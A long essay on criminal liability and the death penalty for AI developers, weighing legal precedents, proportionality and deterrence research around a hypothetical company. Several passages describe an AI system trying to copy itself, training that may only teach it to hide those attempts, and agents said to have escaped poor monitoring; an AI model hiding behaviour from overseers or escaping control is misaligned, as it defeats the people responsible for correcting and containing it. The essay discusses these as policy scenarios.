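In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elmore counts warnings like this against the companies. They are useful evidence that an executive was aware of a danger, and an executive who denied being aware of it might have to testify that the warnings were marketing.

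But a person who publicises a danger and asks for regulation is at least partly responding to it, not disregarding it. This differs from hiding a defect, as prosecutors believed Ford had done. In 1980 they argued that the company was guilty of reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto, because it knew the fuel tank was dangerous and chose to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. An executive could also argue that governments heard the warnings and let the work continue.

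Good-faith disclosure doesn't make the risk acceptable, though. A drunk driver who warns other drivers still endangers them, and most people who hear a warning from an AI company have no way to avoid the risk.

Specific warnings would matter more than general ones. In Park's trial, the prosecutor used a 1970 government letter to him about rodents in a different warehouse to show that he already knew he couldn't rely on his subordinates. Marjorie Knoller of San Francisco ignored repeated warnings about two huge dogs, which had been involved in about thirty incidents before they killed a neighbour in 2001. California's highest court held that she could be guilty of murder if she knew she was endangering someone's life, even if she didn't think death was highly probable. She was sentenced to fifteen years to life. Her husband, who knew about the dogs but wasn't there, faced only a lesser homicide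 charge.

Just Security concludes that AI developers are unlikely to be convicted for knowing about a general danger, but could face legal trouble if they ignored credible warnings of specific and imminent harm. This seems right. At the imagined company, the most damaging evidence would be the safety researcher's first report, followed by the executive's refusal to delay. The month of extra training would help the executive because it shows that the company did something, but how much it helped would depend on whether anyone had good reason to think a month was enough.

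### Orders, permission and benefits

The junior engineer might plead superior orders. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, that defence works only if the person was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not obviously unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as obviously unlawful. An employee can resign, so the first condition is hard to meet. But the engineer would probably never need the defence, because an instruction to keep computers running is not an order to kill anyone.

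The chief executive's better argument is that the official approved the project. The Model Penal Code protects people who reasonably rely on an official statement that their conduct is legal, including a grant of permission that later turns out to be invalid. This defense could defeat a charge of building a forbidden system. It would be less effective against a manslaughter charge, because permission to run the project would not cover running it recklessly. It would fail if the company had hidden the copying from the official.

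The official would then have to explain the decision. If the report made the system look safe, the official may simply have been wrong. An official who understood the danger and approved the project to please a minister would seem closer in guilt to the executive. Criminal charges against an official are possible. In 2021 prosecutors in Michigan charged a former state health director with involuntary manslaughter over deaths linked to the water crisis in Flint, but the state's highest court ruled that they had used an invalid procedure to indict him, and the case ended without deciding whether he was guilty.

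The executive could also argue that the expected cures and wealth justified the risk. Jurors would notice that the executive stood to make a fortune by risking other people's lives. That financial interest is a good reason to distrust the executive's estimate of the benefits, though it doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

### A less careful rival would have built it

Elmore coined the name "the Anthropic Defense" for the claim that "the counterfactual made me do it", which usually means that China or another company would have built the system anyway. The simple form of this argument failed to save Tesch, just as a burglar can't escape conviction by proving that another burglar was waiting outside.

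The best version is that taking part makes everyone safer. Anthropic has publicly described its work as such a bet. Suppose that if the company stays out, a careless rival will build the first superintelligence, with a 20% risk of killing most of humanity. If the company joins the race, it has an even chance of getting there first, and its system would carry a risk of only 10%. The total risk is half of 10% plus half of 20%, or 15%. Joining would save about 400 million lives in expectation, even though the company itself might cause the disaster. The company might also discover safety methods that its rival could copy.

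This is a serious argument, and if the numbers were right, it would be hard to call the executive's decision wicked. But the calculation assumes that the company's arrival doesn't change anyone else's behaviour. If competition made both companies hurry and raised each one's risk by half, the total would be 22.5%, which is worse than staying out. An increase of a third in both risks would be enough to cancel the benefit.

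The industry's history gives some reason to worry about this. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later started another company that he said would be safer. They can't all have been the most careful, but each could sincerely believe that it was reducing the risk while together they sped up the race.

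A Nuremberg court considered a similar defence from Franz Schlegelberger, who ran the German justice ministry in 1941 and 1942. He said he had stayed in office because a worse man would replace him. The judges accepted that there was much truth in this, since his successor was worse, but still sentenced him to life in prison. Schlegelberger had helped make the courts a tool of persecution, which is much worse than taking a risk in the hope of preventing a bigger one. But the case shows that a court may convict a defendant even if it accepts that his replacement would have been worse.

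A court could test whether the executive really believed the argument. Someone trying to reduce the total risk would support laws that bind every company, promise to stop if the others did, and use any lead over the rivals to slow down. Elmore complains that Anthropic accepts responsibility for being only "a tick above their worst competitor". At the imagined company, the prosecutor would ask how far behind the nearest rival was when the executive refused the delay. If it was a year behind, the executive could have waited without losing the lead. A lead of only a week would make the defence much more believable, and even a failed defence could justify a shorter sentence.

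### Are safety researchers accomplices?

Some campaigners regard safety researchers at AI companies as enablers who give the companies' work respectability and help turn dangerous prototypes into products. There is some evidence for the claim about products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them worried about safety, developed a way to train AI on human preferences. The method later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell.

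This is weak as a legal accusation. Drosihn was acquitted in the Zyklon B case because he could not influence the deliveries, and the safety researcher could not stop the project either. Unlike Drosihn, the researcher contributed to the project, but did so to make the system less dangerous. Reducing a risk is not usually reckless, even if some of it remains. Treating the researcher as an accomplice would also leave the work to people who cared less about the danger.

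The critics have a better case against a researcher who believes the system is still too dangerous but helps release it. Suppose the researcher suspected that the month of training had only taught the system to hide its attempts at copying. Leaving this suspicion out of the report could mislead the official into approving the project, and the researcher might then be as reckless as the executive.

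Prosecutors would still have to prove that the researcher meant to mislead or knew about the danger. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, U.S. prosecutors brought only one person to trial, Mark Forkner, a technical pilot they accused of deceiving regulators about the plane's software. His lawyers said he was a scapegoat, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him.

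## Would the death penalty be lawful and proportionate?

In most countries, a court that convicted the chief executive of the imagined company could not impose a death sentence. A Chinese court might impose one. An American court might be able to if the executive had broken a ban and people had died. If nobody had died, the US Constitution would probably rule out execution, unless the Supreme Court treated the crime as an offence against the state.

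### The Rosenbergs

The United States has executed people partly because of deaths that a judge expected to happen later. Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer, led a small Soviet spy ring in the 1940s. Prosecutors charged him and his wife Ethel with conspiring to commit espionage in wartime. *The Rosenberg Trial* (Kobrick, 2013) explains that they had to prove a common plan and one act that furthered it, but not that any secret had reached the Soviets.

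In April 1951 Judge Irving Kaufman told Julius and Ethel Rosenberg that their crime was "worse than murder". A murderer kills only the victim, he reasoned, whereas they had given the Russians the atomic bomb years early. In his opinion this had already caused the Korean War, with more than 50,000 casualties, and millions more might die. When President Eisenhower refused them clemency, he similarly said that the crime "far exceeds" the killing of a citizen and could lead to many thousands of deaths. The government electrocuted them on June 19, 1953.

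Kaufman was probably wrong about the consequences. Leading atomic scientists later concluded that the information Julius had passed on was of little value. The case against Ethel was weaker than the case against Julius. Her brother David Greenglass, who had stolen the information from the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified that she typed up his notes. Years later, he admitted that he had said this only to protect his wife. Soviet cables that the US government released in 1995 confirmed that Julius was a spy, but suggested that Ethel knew about the spying without taking part. J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, had proposed prosecuting her as a "lever" to make her husband talk. Greenglass cooperated with the prosecutors and was free by 1960.

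A judge sentencing an AI developer could easily repeat these mistakes. The judge would have to estimate how many people the developer's work might kill, at a time when the public was terrified. The judge might also rely on testimony from the developer's colleagues who were trying to save themselves.

### Capital laws for dangerous technology

Two days before the execution, Justice William O. Douglas postponed it because he thought Kaufman might have applied the wrong law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* allowed death for passing on atomic secrets only if the defendant intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended the sentence, and the Rosenbergs' jury had made no recommendation. The Court returned from its summer break and overruled Douglas by six votes to three, and the couple were executed that evening.

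The same Act made it a crime to build an atomic weapon without permission. This was probably the closest American law has come to a death penalty for developing a dangerous technology. But the death penalty again required an intent to injure the United States and a recommendation from the jury. Someone who built a bomb without intending to hurt the country or help another one faced at most five years in prison. Congress set that limit a year after Hiroshima, when the technology was already known to work.

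In 1969 Congress abolished the death penalty for this crime and doubled the basic maximum sentence to ten years, according to the U.S. Code's *Enforcement of Chapter*. Congress has since raised the penalty for illegally making an atomic weapon to at least 25 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result, but that section still does not allow execution.

Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person who uses a weapon of mass destruction can get life in prison, or death "if death results". The definition covers bombs and other destructive devices, and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but doesn't mention software. A prosecutor could argue that an AI that released a deadly virus had used a biological weapon, but would still have to show that the developer had used the weapon.

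China has executed people who endangered the public for money. Its dairy suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk so that it would pass protein tests. In 2008 the milk made about 300,000 babies ill, and six died. In November 2009 the government executed Zhang Yujun, who had made and sold hundreds of tonnes of a powder containing melamine, and Geng Jinping, who had sold contaminated milk. Tian Wenhua, who ran Sanlu, the dairy company at the centre of the scandal, got life in prison. In 2007 China also executed Zheng Xiaoyu, a former head of its food and drug regulator, for taking bribes from drug companies and neglecting his duties.

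Zhang's case is the best precedent for executing an AI developer who causes a disaster, because he wanted to sell powder rather than kill babies. The court convicted him of endangering public safety by dangerous means. Under Chinese law, that crime carries three to ten years in prison if nobody suffers serious harm, and anything up to death if somebody does. It covers people who knowingly allow harm as well as those who want it. But a person who foresaw the harm and too readily believed it was avoidable counts as negligent, and can get no more than seven years. An AI executive would surely claim to belong in that group, and could add that melamine has no proper use in milk, whereas people want AI for many good reasons.

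| Law | Conduct | Must people die? | State of mind | Does it cover the reckless developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic weapons law, 1946–1969 | Making an atomic weapon without permission | No | Intent to injure the United States | No |
| US law on weapons of mass destruction | Using such a weapon | Yes | At least a deliberate act of violence in reckless disregard for life | Very doubtful |
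| US espionage law | Passing on certain defence secrets, such as those about nuclear weapons | No | Intent, or reason to believe, that they will injure the United States or help a foreign country | No, unless the developer passes on secrets |
| China's public safety law | Endangering the public by dangerous means | Yes, or suffer serious injury or heavy losses | Wanting the harm or knowingly allowing it | Possibly |

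### International limits

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also bars retroactive punishment, lets countries that still have the death penalty use it only for "the most serious crimes". In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty, said in General Comment No. 36 that this means crimes of extreme gravity "involving intentional killing". Attempted murder never qualifies, and neither does a minor role in a murder, such as supplying the means. The committee would therefore probably have objected to the British hanging Tesch for selling the gas.

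On this interpretation, a government could execute a developer who had deliberately used AI to commit mass murder, but not a reckless one, even if the reckless developer's system had killed millions of people. The comment carries great weight but is not itself a treaty. When the United States joined the treaty, it reserved the right to execute anyone except a pregnant woman under its existing or future laws, and several European governments objected. China never ratified the treaty. The committee's interpretation therefore has the least effect in the two countries where most of the leading companies work.

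An international tribunal would almost certainly not sentence anyone to death either. The International Criminal Court has no death penalty, even for genocide. It can normally impose up to thirty years in prison, or life when the extreme gravity of the crime justifies it. The UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda could also impose at most life imprisonment.

Rwanda's government resented this. It voted against creating the UN tribunal, partly because the organisers of the 1994 genocide would get prison while lower-ranking killers faced death in Rwandan courts. In April 1998 it executed 22 people in public by firing squad. It abolished the death penalty in 2007, which helped persuade the tribunal and foreign governments to send it suspects for trial. If an international court tried the heads of AI companies while national courts tried their staff, the staff could likewise receive harsher sentences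 than their bosses.

More than 110 countries have abolished the death penalty for all crimes, including Britain, France, Germany and Canada. European governments will not extradite suspects without an assurance that they will not be executed. If an executive fled to Paris, an American prosecutor seeking the death penalty would therefore have trouble getting them extradited, and would probably have to settle for life in prison.

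### The opening that "treason" might create

The word "treason" could make a practical difference in American law. A Louisiana jury sentenced Patrick Kennedy to death for raping his eight-year-old stepdaughter. In 2008 the Supreme Court overturned the sentence by five votes to four. It held that, among crimes against individuals, only those that take the victim's life can be punished by death.

In *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, as reprinted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, the majority accepted that the raped girl may have suffered more than the victim of a sudden killing, but decided that no other crime against a person matches murder in "severity and irrevocability". It found that 44 states did not allow execution for child rape, and that nobody in the country had been executed since 1964 for a crime that didn't involve a killing. It also feared that the crime would "overwhelm a decent person's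 judgment", so that juries would impose death arbitrarily. Jurors in an AI case would find it even harder to stay calm, because the defendant would have endangered them and their children.

The ruling did not cover offences against the state. SCOTUSblog's *Death penalty barred for child rape* explained that it left open "a possible death sentence for treason", and the judges also named espionage, terrorism and running a major drug operation. The U.S. Code's *Death Sentence* (2024) still allows death sentences for treason or espionage even if nobody died. Under it, jurors must consider as an aggravating factor whether the defendant "knowingly created a grave risk of death", which is what campaigners accuse AI developers of doing. Some states also allow the death penalty for treason or other crimes that involve no killing, but nobody is on death row for any of these crimes, according to the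 Death Penalty Information Center's *Crimes Punishable By Death*.

If a developer breaks a ban and nobody dies, *Kennedy* seems to forbid execution for the crime of endangering eight billion individuals, but it doesn't decide whether execution is allowed for betraying the state.

But Congress cannot call dangerous AI development treason, because treason under the Constitution requires an intent to betray. It could create a new crime under another name without that requirement, but it would then have to persuade the Supreme Court that endangering humanity is an offence against the state.

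There is a decent argument for this, because a disaster that killed most Americans would destroy their government too. The judges also put drug trafficking in this category, though it involves no betrayal. But nearly any crime threatens the state if it has enough victims, so this reasoning could leave little of the limit the court had just drawn.

*Kennedy* declined to rule on the death penalty for treason, so it didn't approve it either. The Heritage Foundation's *Punishment of Treason* notes that the First Congress made treason punishable by death, which supporters of execution can cite. But old laws are a poor guide to what is proportionate today. In 1878 the federal government could still execute someone for destroying a ship at sea to defraud an insurer, according to the Congressional Research Service.

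The limit may not last. Florida in 2023 and Tennessee in 2024 passed laws designed to bring the issue back to the Supreme Court, according to *Supreme Court protected child rapists from execution. Two states said no* (Rogers, 2026). All five judges in the majority have left the court, while three of the four dissenters were still on it when that article appeared in July. *Child rape, the death penalty, and a ruling five states want overturned* (Rogers, 2026) predicted that the decisive case would come from Florida. If the court abandons the limit, it will matter much less whether humanity counts as a state.

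### If the system kills people

The Supreme Court has also considered death sentences for people who took part in a fatal crime without intending anyone to die. In 1975 Earl Enmund waited in a car near a Florida farmhouse while his accomplices robbed and shot an elderly couple. The court overturned his death sentence in 1982 because he had not killed, tried to kill, or intended that anyone be killed.

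Five years later the court took a harsher view of Ricky and Raymond Tison. They had smuggled guns into an Arizona prison and helped their father, a convicted murderer, escape with another killer. The group stopped a passing family's car, and the two escaped prisoners shot a couple, their two-year-old son and their teenage niece. The brothers had not fired the shots or planned the killings. The court held that a death sentence can be constitutional for a major participant in a serious crime who shows "reckless indifference to human life". Arizona courts later replaced the brothers' death sentences with life in prison.

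The head of an AI company is a major participant. If a ban made the project a serious crime and the system then killed two million people, a prosecutor could argue that the executive was more like the Tisons than Enmund, because the executive had been warned about a specific danger and had the final decision. The defence would answer that the Tisons gave guns to known murderers, while the executive spent a month trying to make the system safe. It would be hard to call the executive indifferent unless that effort was only for show.

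Without a ban, the prosecutor would have more trouble, because the Tisons' case concerned deaths during a serious crime, and building AI is legal. For most capital crimes, federal law also requires at least that the defendant "intentionally and specifically engaged in an act of violence" and knew that it created a grave risk of death. Training a model is not normally an act of violence. The aggravating factor for multiple killings applies only if the defendant killed or tried to kill intentionally, so it would not cover two million accidental deaths. A prosecutor could instead rely on the profit motive or the risk to other people. The defence could point to a clean record and to any equally guilty colleague who had escaped a death sentence by cooperating.

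Congress or a state could write a new law that avoided these obstacles, but it would have to do so before the developer acted.

### Eighty million expected deaths

A lawful death sentence can still be unjust. Suppose an executive believes that an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and launches it anyway. If the estimate is right, the expected death toll is 80 million, roughly that of the Second World War, but there is a 99% chance that the launch kills nobody.

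Some people think the launch is graver than murder regardless of the outcome. If the police could prevent either this launch or a single murder, they should prevent the launch. The people at risk never agreed to the danger, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to compensate them or learn from the mistake. Kaufman and Eisenhower judged the Rosenbergs by a similar comparison, between the one victim of a murder and the millions who might die because of the Rosenbergs' crime.

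However, the importance of preventing an act is a poor measure of how much punishment the person deserves. A transport minister who raises the speed limit, knowing that about a hundred more people will die each year, can expect to cause more deaths than almost any murderer, but nobody thinks the minister should be executed. The minister has the authority to make that decision and weighs the deaths against benefits to the public. The comparison shows that guilt depends on more than the number of expected deaths, though it does not excuse an AI executive, who has much less authority to decide for the world.

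Basing punishment on expected deaths would also condemn people who have done very little wrong. In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent examined an argument that particle collider experiments were safe because the chance of their destroying the Earth was less than 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive, that limit still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Kent concluded that the experiments needed a better safety argument. But a physicist who accepted a risk as high as that limit would look like a mass murderer under this rule.

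People who think that punishment should follow intent and actual wrongdoing avoid this result. Immanuel Kant, one of the best-known philosophical defenders of execution, held that even a society about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. But he was demanding a life for a life, so he would have had no such argument against a developer whose system turned out to be harmless.

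Proportionality also requires courts to rank offenders by how serious their crimes are. A developer who wants AI to exterminate humanity is worse than one who recklessly risks it but hopes it won't happen. If a court executed the reckless developer, it would have no heavier sentence left for the one who wanted extinction. Supporters of execution could accept this, since courts already give the same maximum sentence to murderers whose culpability differs a great deal. But the need to distinguish between the two developers is a good reason to keep the maximum for people who intend to kill.

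The expected number of deaths also depends on the probability of catastrophe, and experts' estimates of it differ by a factor of at least 100,000. The launch has 8,000 expected deaths if the true risk is one in a million, and 800 million if it is 10%. No experiment can safely settle which estimate is right. A regulator can reasonably stop a project because the risk might be high, but a court needs to be much surer before it executes someone. If the court used the executive's own estimate, it would again penalise whoever took the warnings most seriously.

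### Punishing bad luck

Suppose the heads of two companies launch equally dangerous AI systems for the same reasons. One system kills two million people, while the other works perfectly. Most people would want a much heavier punishment for the first executive, although the only difference between the two was luck.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this problem moral luck. Nagel compared a drunk driver who kills a child with one who drives just as badly along an empty street. Almost everyone blames the first driver more, even though it seems unfair to blame people for what they cannot control.

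*Crime and Culpability*, a work of legal theory, argues that results never affect what a person deserves. On that view, the two executives deserve the same punishment. This helps campaigners who want to punish developers before a disaster, but it doesn't favour execution, because the right punishment for both could just as well be the milder sentence that people would consider fair for the lucky executive.

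Courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even when the attempt failed only by luck. David Lewis's 1989 essay *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* compares this to a lottery in which the offender's risk of severe punishment matches the risk to the victim. Lewis left open whether such a lottery was just.

If a country executed developers only after a disaster, an executive who took a 1% risk with other people's lives would also face a 1% risk of execution, which is somewhat fair. But if the disaster killed everyone, the executive would die too, without any court's involvement. The death penalty would add to the executive's own risk only in disasters that killed other people and left the executive alive.

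### Arendt on hanging Eichmann

Israel tried Adolf Eichmann for crimes against actual, not merely potential, victims. It had abolished the death penalty for ordinary murder in 1954 but kept it for Nazi crimes, and it hanged him in 1962. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, criticised much of the court's reasoning but agreed with the sentence.

In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Hannah Arendt wrote the speech she thought the judges should have given. In it, she argued that Eichmann had supported a policy of refusing to share the earth with the Jews and several other peoples, as though he and his superiors had the right to decide who should live in the world, so nobody could be expected to want to share the earth with him. "This is the reason, and the only reason, you must hang," she concluded.

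A campaigner could adapt Arendt's argument to AI by saying that a developer who gambles with extinction also assumes a right to decide whether other people go on living. The argument does not depend on hatred, since Arendt insisted that the court should judge what Eichmann had done, whatever his motives. The argument would fit a developer who deliberately built machines to replace humanity.

Arendt's argument for executing Eichmann fits the reckless developer much less well. Eichmann knew that the trains he organised were taking people to their deaths, while the developer hopes to go on sharing the earth with everybody. When Eichmann suggested that almost anyone in his place might have done the same, Arendt answered that there was an abyss between what he did and what others might have done. She was talking about potential criminals, not potential victims, but someone who takes her distinction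 between the actual and the potential seriously should hesitate to execute a developer for deaths that never happened.

Several prominent Israelis opposed Eichmann's hanging. The philosopher Martin Buber asked Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion to prevent it and called it a historic mistake. He feared it would let young Germans feel that someone had atoned for their country's guilt. The scholar Gershom Scholem worried that people would treat Eichmann's death as the end of the matter. After an AI disaster, hanging a few executives might likewise distract people from the investors, officials and voters who had let the race continue.

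Other critics said that no punishment could match a crime like Eichmann's. Arendt agreed in a sense, but replied that a man could hardly escape punishment because he had helped to murder millions rather than one. Her reply is a convincing case for punishing Eichmann, but it doesn't show that he had to be executed, since life in prison would also have been a punishment.

### The risk of executing the wrong person

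The usual case for execution rests on desert, deterrence and preventing further offences. Whether the threat would change what developers do is a separate empirical question. Execution has one advantage over prison in stopping a developer from building another system, since no government can reverse it. A government that wanted a superintelligence might quietly release the person who knew how to build one, much as the Americans freed Alfried Krupp.

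But that permanence is also the main argument against the death penalty. In 2014 the legal scholar Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated that at least 4% of people American courts sentence to death are innocent. A court trying an AI executive would be unlikely to convict someone who had never worked at the company, but more likely to make a mistake about the science.

Texas appears to have made a mistake of that kind in 2004, when it executed Cameron Todd Willingham for murdering his three daughters by setting fire to their home. Fire experts later found that the investigators had no scientific basis for calling the fire arson. Investigators have studied house fires for generations, but nobody has ever studied a superintelligence, so a court might execute an executive for a launch that researchers later showed was never dangerous, or for an attack that someone else's system carried out.

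An execution would also destroy evidence. If the system were still causing harm, its developers might know how to stop it, and investigators might need to question them again years later, which a life sentence would allow.

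## Would the threat of punishment make a catastrophe less likely?

The threat of punishment could help prevent a catastrophe if governments banned the dangerous work and developers expected to be caught. The threat of a trial after a disaster would probably do much less, and nobody has shown that the death penalty would make the threat more effective.

Deterrence means preventing crime through fear of punishment. In the simplest theory, people compare what they would gain from a crime with the expected punishment, which is the likelihood of being punished multiplied by the severity of the punishment. A 10% chance of twenty years in prison is an expected punishment of two years. Elmore was relying on deterrence when she warned AI workers about the Berkeley trials.

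### A threat that applies in 2% of cases

Suppose the head of an AI company believes that a project has an 80% chance of going well, a 10% chance of causing a disaster that society survives, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. (These figures are invented.) Suppose also that the government has promised to try developers after any disaster and to imprison the guilty for twenty years.

The executive could be tried only after a disaster that people survive, because there would be no crime to prosecute if the project went well and no court left if everyone died. If the chance of such a disaster is 10% and the chance of conviction after it is 20%, the executive would be punished in 2% of cases. With a twenty-year sentence, the expected punishment is about five months.

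Suppose the executive would accept five years in prison in exchange for the wealth and fame that success would bring. An 80% chance of success is then worth four years in prison, which outweighs the expected punishment of five months. Doubling the sentence to forty years would raise the expected punishment to less than ten months. Even if conviction after a survivable disaster were certain, a twenty-year sentence would mean an expected punishment of only two years.

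A ban changes the sum because the developer commits the crime by doing the work, whatever happens afterwards.

| Outcome | Chance | Trial only after a disaster | Ban on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project goes well | 80% | No crime | A crime and a court |
| A disaster that society survives | 10% | A crime and a court | A crime and a court |
| Extinction | 10% | No court | No court, unless the police act before the launch |

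If prosecutors act only after the launch, the same 20% chance of conviction now applies in 90% of cases. Punishment becomes nine times as likely, at 18%, and the expected punishment is 3.6 years. A 25% chance of conviction would raise the expected punishment to 4.5 years, which outweighs the gain.

This assumes that the government would prosecute a developer whose forbidden system had just cured cancer. If it wouldn't, the figure falls back to 2%. A ban therefore needs inspectors who catch developers before launch, when the authorities can also stop the project and don't have to rely on fear of punishment.

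Execution adds little to the threat of a trial after a disaster. For an executive who already accepts a 10% chance of dying with everyone else, a possible death sentence would raise the chance of dying to 12%. Campaigners can reply that an executive who expects a rival to build the system anyway doesn't think quitting would remove the risk of dying in the disaster, but it would remove the risk of execution, because a court would punish only people who took part.

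A threat that applies only after a survivable disaster also gives developers no extra reason to prevent extinction. A safeguard that stopped a rogue AI halfway through its attack would save billions of lives, but it would leave a court able to try the developer. The threat therefore gives executives a reason to leave the safeguard out, though few would act on it, since the safeguard might save their own lives too.

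How much the threat deters an executive also depends on how likely they think a disaster is. An executive who puts the chance of a survivable disaster at 0.1% would put the chance of prison at 0.02%. Fear of a later trial might therefore drive out the people who take the danger seriously and leave the work to those who don't. A ban would affect both groups more equally, because an inspector can catch a sceptic as easily as someone who is worried.

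### Does execution deter better than prison?

The fullest review of the American evidence is the National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012). Its committee examined more than three decades of research on executions and homicide. Some studies concluded that executions saved many lives, others that they increased murder, and others that they made no difference. The committee decided that the research was "not informative" about which was right and advised policymakers not to use it.

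The studies had two basic faults. First, none of them took account of how severe the prison sentences were, which matters for judging whether execution deters more than a long prison sentence does. A state that executes more people may also keep murderers in prison for longer, so a researcher could mistake the effect of prison for the effect of execution. Second, the studies relied on unverified assumptions about how potential murderers judge the risk of execution. Only 15% of the people whom American courts had sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed, and even a well-informed researcher would struggle to calculate the odds for a particular killer.

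The National Research Council stressed that this lack of evidence favours neither side, so opponents of execution can't cite the review as proof that it fails to deter. But a government that proposes to kill people to save others should have some evidence that executions deter, and the review found no usable evidence.

A newer study, Oliphant's *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates* (2022), compared four states that halted executions (Illinois, New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania) with weighted combinations of other states, using data from 1979 to 2019. If executions deter murder, halting them should have increased it. Homicide fell slightly in all four states, though by no more than chance could explain. This is a weak test because these states had rarely executed anyone; New Jersey had not done so since 1963.

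The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on an essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the chance of being caught deters people far more than even draconian punishment. Short prison sentences may deter, but making long ones longer has a very modest effect at best. Nagin later called the evidence that certainty of punishment deters "far more convincing and consistent" than the evidence for severity, in a review quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*.

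These findings don't fit the simple formula, in which doubling the sentence deters as much as doubling the chance of serving it. There is also a difference between catching people and convicting them, since the National Institute of Justice found no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction or imprisonment increases deterrence. Inspecting data centres may therefore do more to prevent a catastrophe than holding a famous tribunal.

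The psychologist Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, adds that people respond to how likely they think punishment is, regardless of the actual likelihood. He reports that deterrence often works but is an expensive way to achieve small gains, and that other methods can work as well or better for less.

### Executives are not ordinary murderers

Prison might deter AI executives better than it deters most criminals. Many people commit murder in a rage or while drunk, without thinking about the sentence, but the head of an AI company plans for years. According to the National Institute of Justice, harsher sentences do little to deter crime, partly because criminals don't know the penalties for particular crimes. An AI executive would have excellent lawyers and know the penalties exactly, and would also have a fortune and a reputation to lose.

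Price-fixing offers some evidence that the threat of prison can deter corporate crime. US Justice Department officials have described cartels that fixed prices in other parts of the world but stayed out of the American market because their managers feared American prisons.

But good lawyers also make conviction less likely. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* notes that executives rarely face punishment for corporate crime, and that the punishment is often weak. An executive who expects to end disease might also consider the risk of prison worth taking.

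Research on corporate crime is more relevant here than research on murder. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of laws, punishments, regulation and mixtures of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulation significantly deterred companies, and it didn't do so consistently. Mixtures deterred both companies and individuals. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), a response to the review, pointed out that researchers still had to work out which mixture is best and how to combine punishment with persuasion.

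Regulators can learn from repeated offences, such as a company polluting a river every few months, but nobody can learn to prevent extinction by trial and error. Still, the evidence from pollution cases favours regular inspections, backed by the possibility of prosecution, over the distant prospect of a single high-profile trial.

### Silence about danger

An executive who fears that a written estimate of the danger will be used in court has a reason to tell staff not to write one. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's civil suit over the Hugging Face attack, accuses OpenAI of testing "models it knew to be dangerous". A cautious company lawyer who read that might advise engineers to discuss their worries by phone rather than in writing.

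But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of monitoring its agents badly and of having "ignored or missed signs" that they had escaped. If courts accept this approach, a company can't protect itself by avoiding evidence of danger. Legislators could encourage honesty in the same way, by punishing a failure to test a system as well as a decision to ignore the results.

An Italian case shows how prosecutions can frighten experts. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter because they had reassured the people of L'Aquila shortly before an earthquake killed more than 300 of them. The head of the national commission that assessed such risks resigned in protest, saying it could not work under these conditions. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. Since the scientists had been accused of false reassurance, the case might equally have encouraged other experts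 to exaggerate danger, which also leaves the public with worse advice.

Severe penalties could also silence whistleblowers, because an engineer who has spent a year working on a forbidden system can't report it without confessing to a crime.

Amnesty is the obvious remedy, and it has worked against cartels. Under rules the US Justice Department adopted in 1993, the first company to confess to price-fixing can escape prosecution, along with employees who cooperate. Applications for leniency then rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first, and a similar rule for AI would make it hard for the leaders of a secret project to trust their staff. The leniency that Elmore and Miller suggest would be more useful if it were written into law, because an engineer would then know what the immunity covered before speaking.

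The drawbacks are that some guilty people go free and that witnesses may lie to protect themselves or their families, as Ethel Rosenberg's brother did.

A safe harbour is more limited than an amnesty, because it protects only the act of disclosure. American pilots can send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar law for AI could stop prosecutors from using a company's report that a system had tried to copy itself, provided the company reported it promptly. The company would still be fully liable for what it did next, and an executive who reported the attempt and then launched the system anyway would have no protection.

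### Leaders with nothing left to lose

If starting a forbidden project carried the death penalty, an executive who had started one would gain nothing in court by stopping. The executive might even hurry, hoping a superintelligence would make its owner too powerful to arrest. Penalties should therefore rise with each stage of the work, and legislators could spare anyone who stops early and hands over the system.

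Such a promise works only if people believe it. In 2003 Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, gave up power and accepted asylum in Nigeria. Three years later Nigeria handed him over for trial, and he is now serving a fifty-year sentence for helping rebels commit atrocities in Sierra Leone. The victims deserved that trial, but the next leader offered asylum has good reason to refuse it.

Developers could also move abroad. The cartels that avoided the United States kept fixing prices elsewhere, and an AI company could likewise take its engineers to a country without a ban. Governments could keep developing dangerous AI in secret. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Scientists have little reason to fear prison when their own government has ordered the work.

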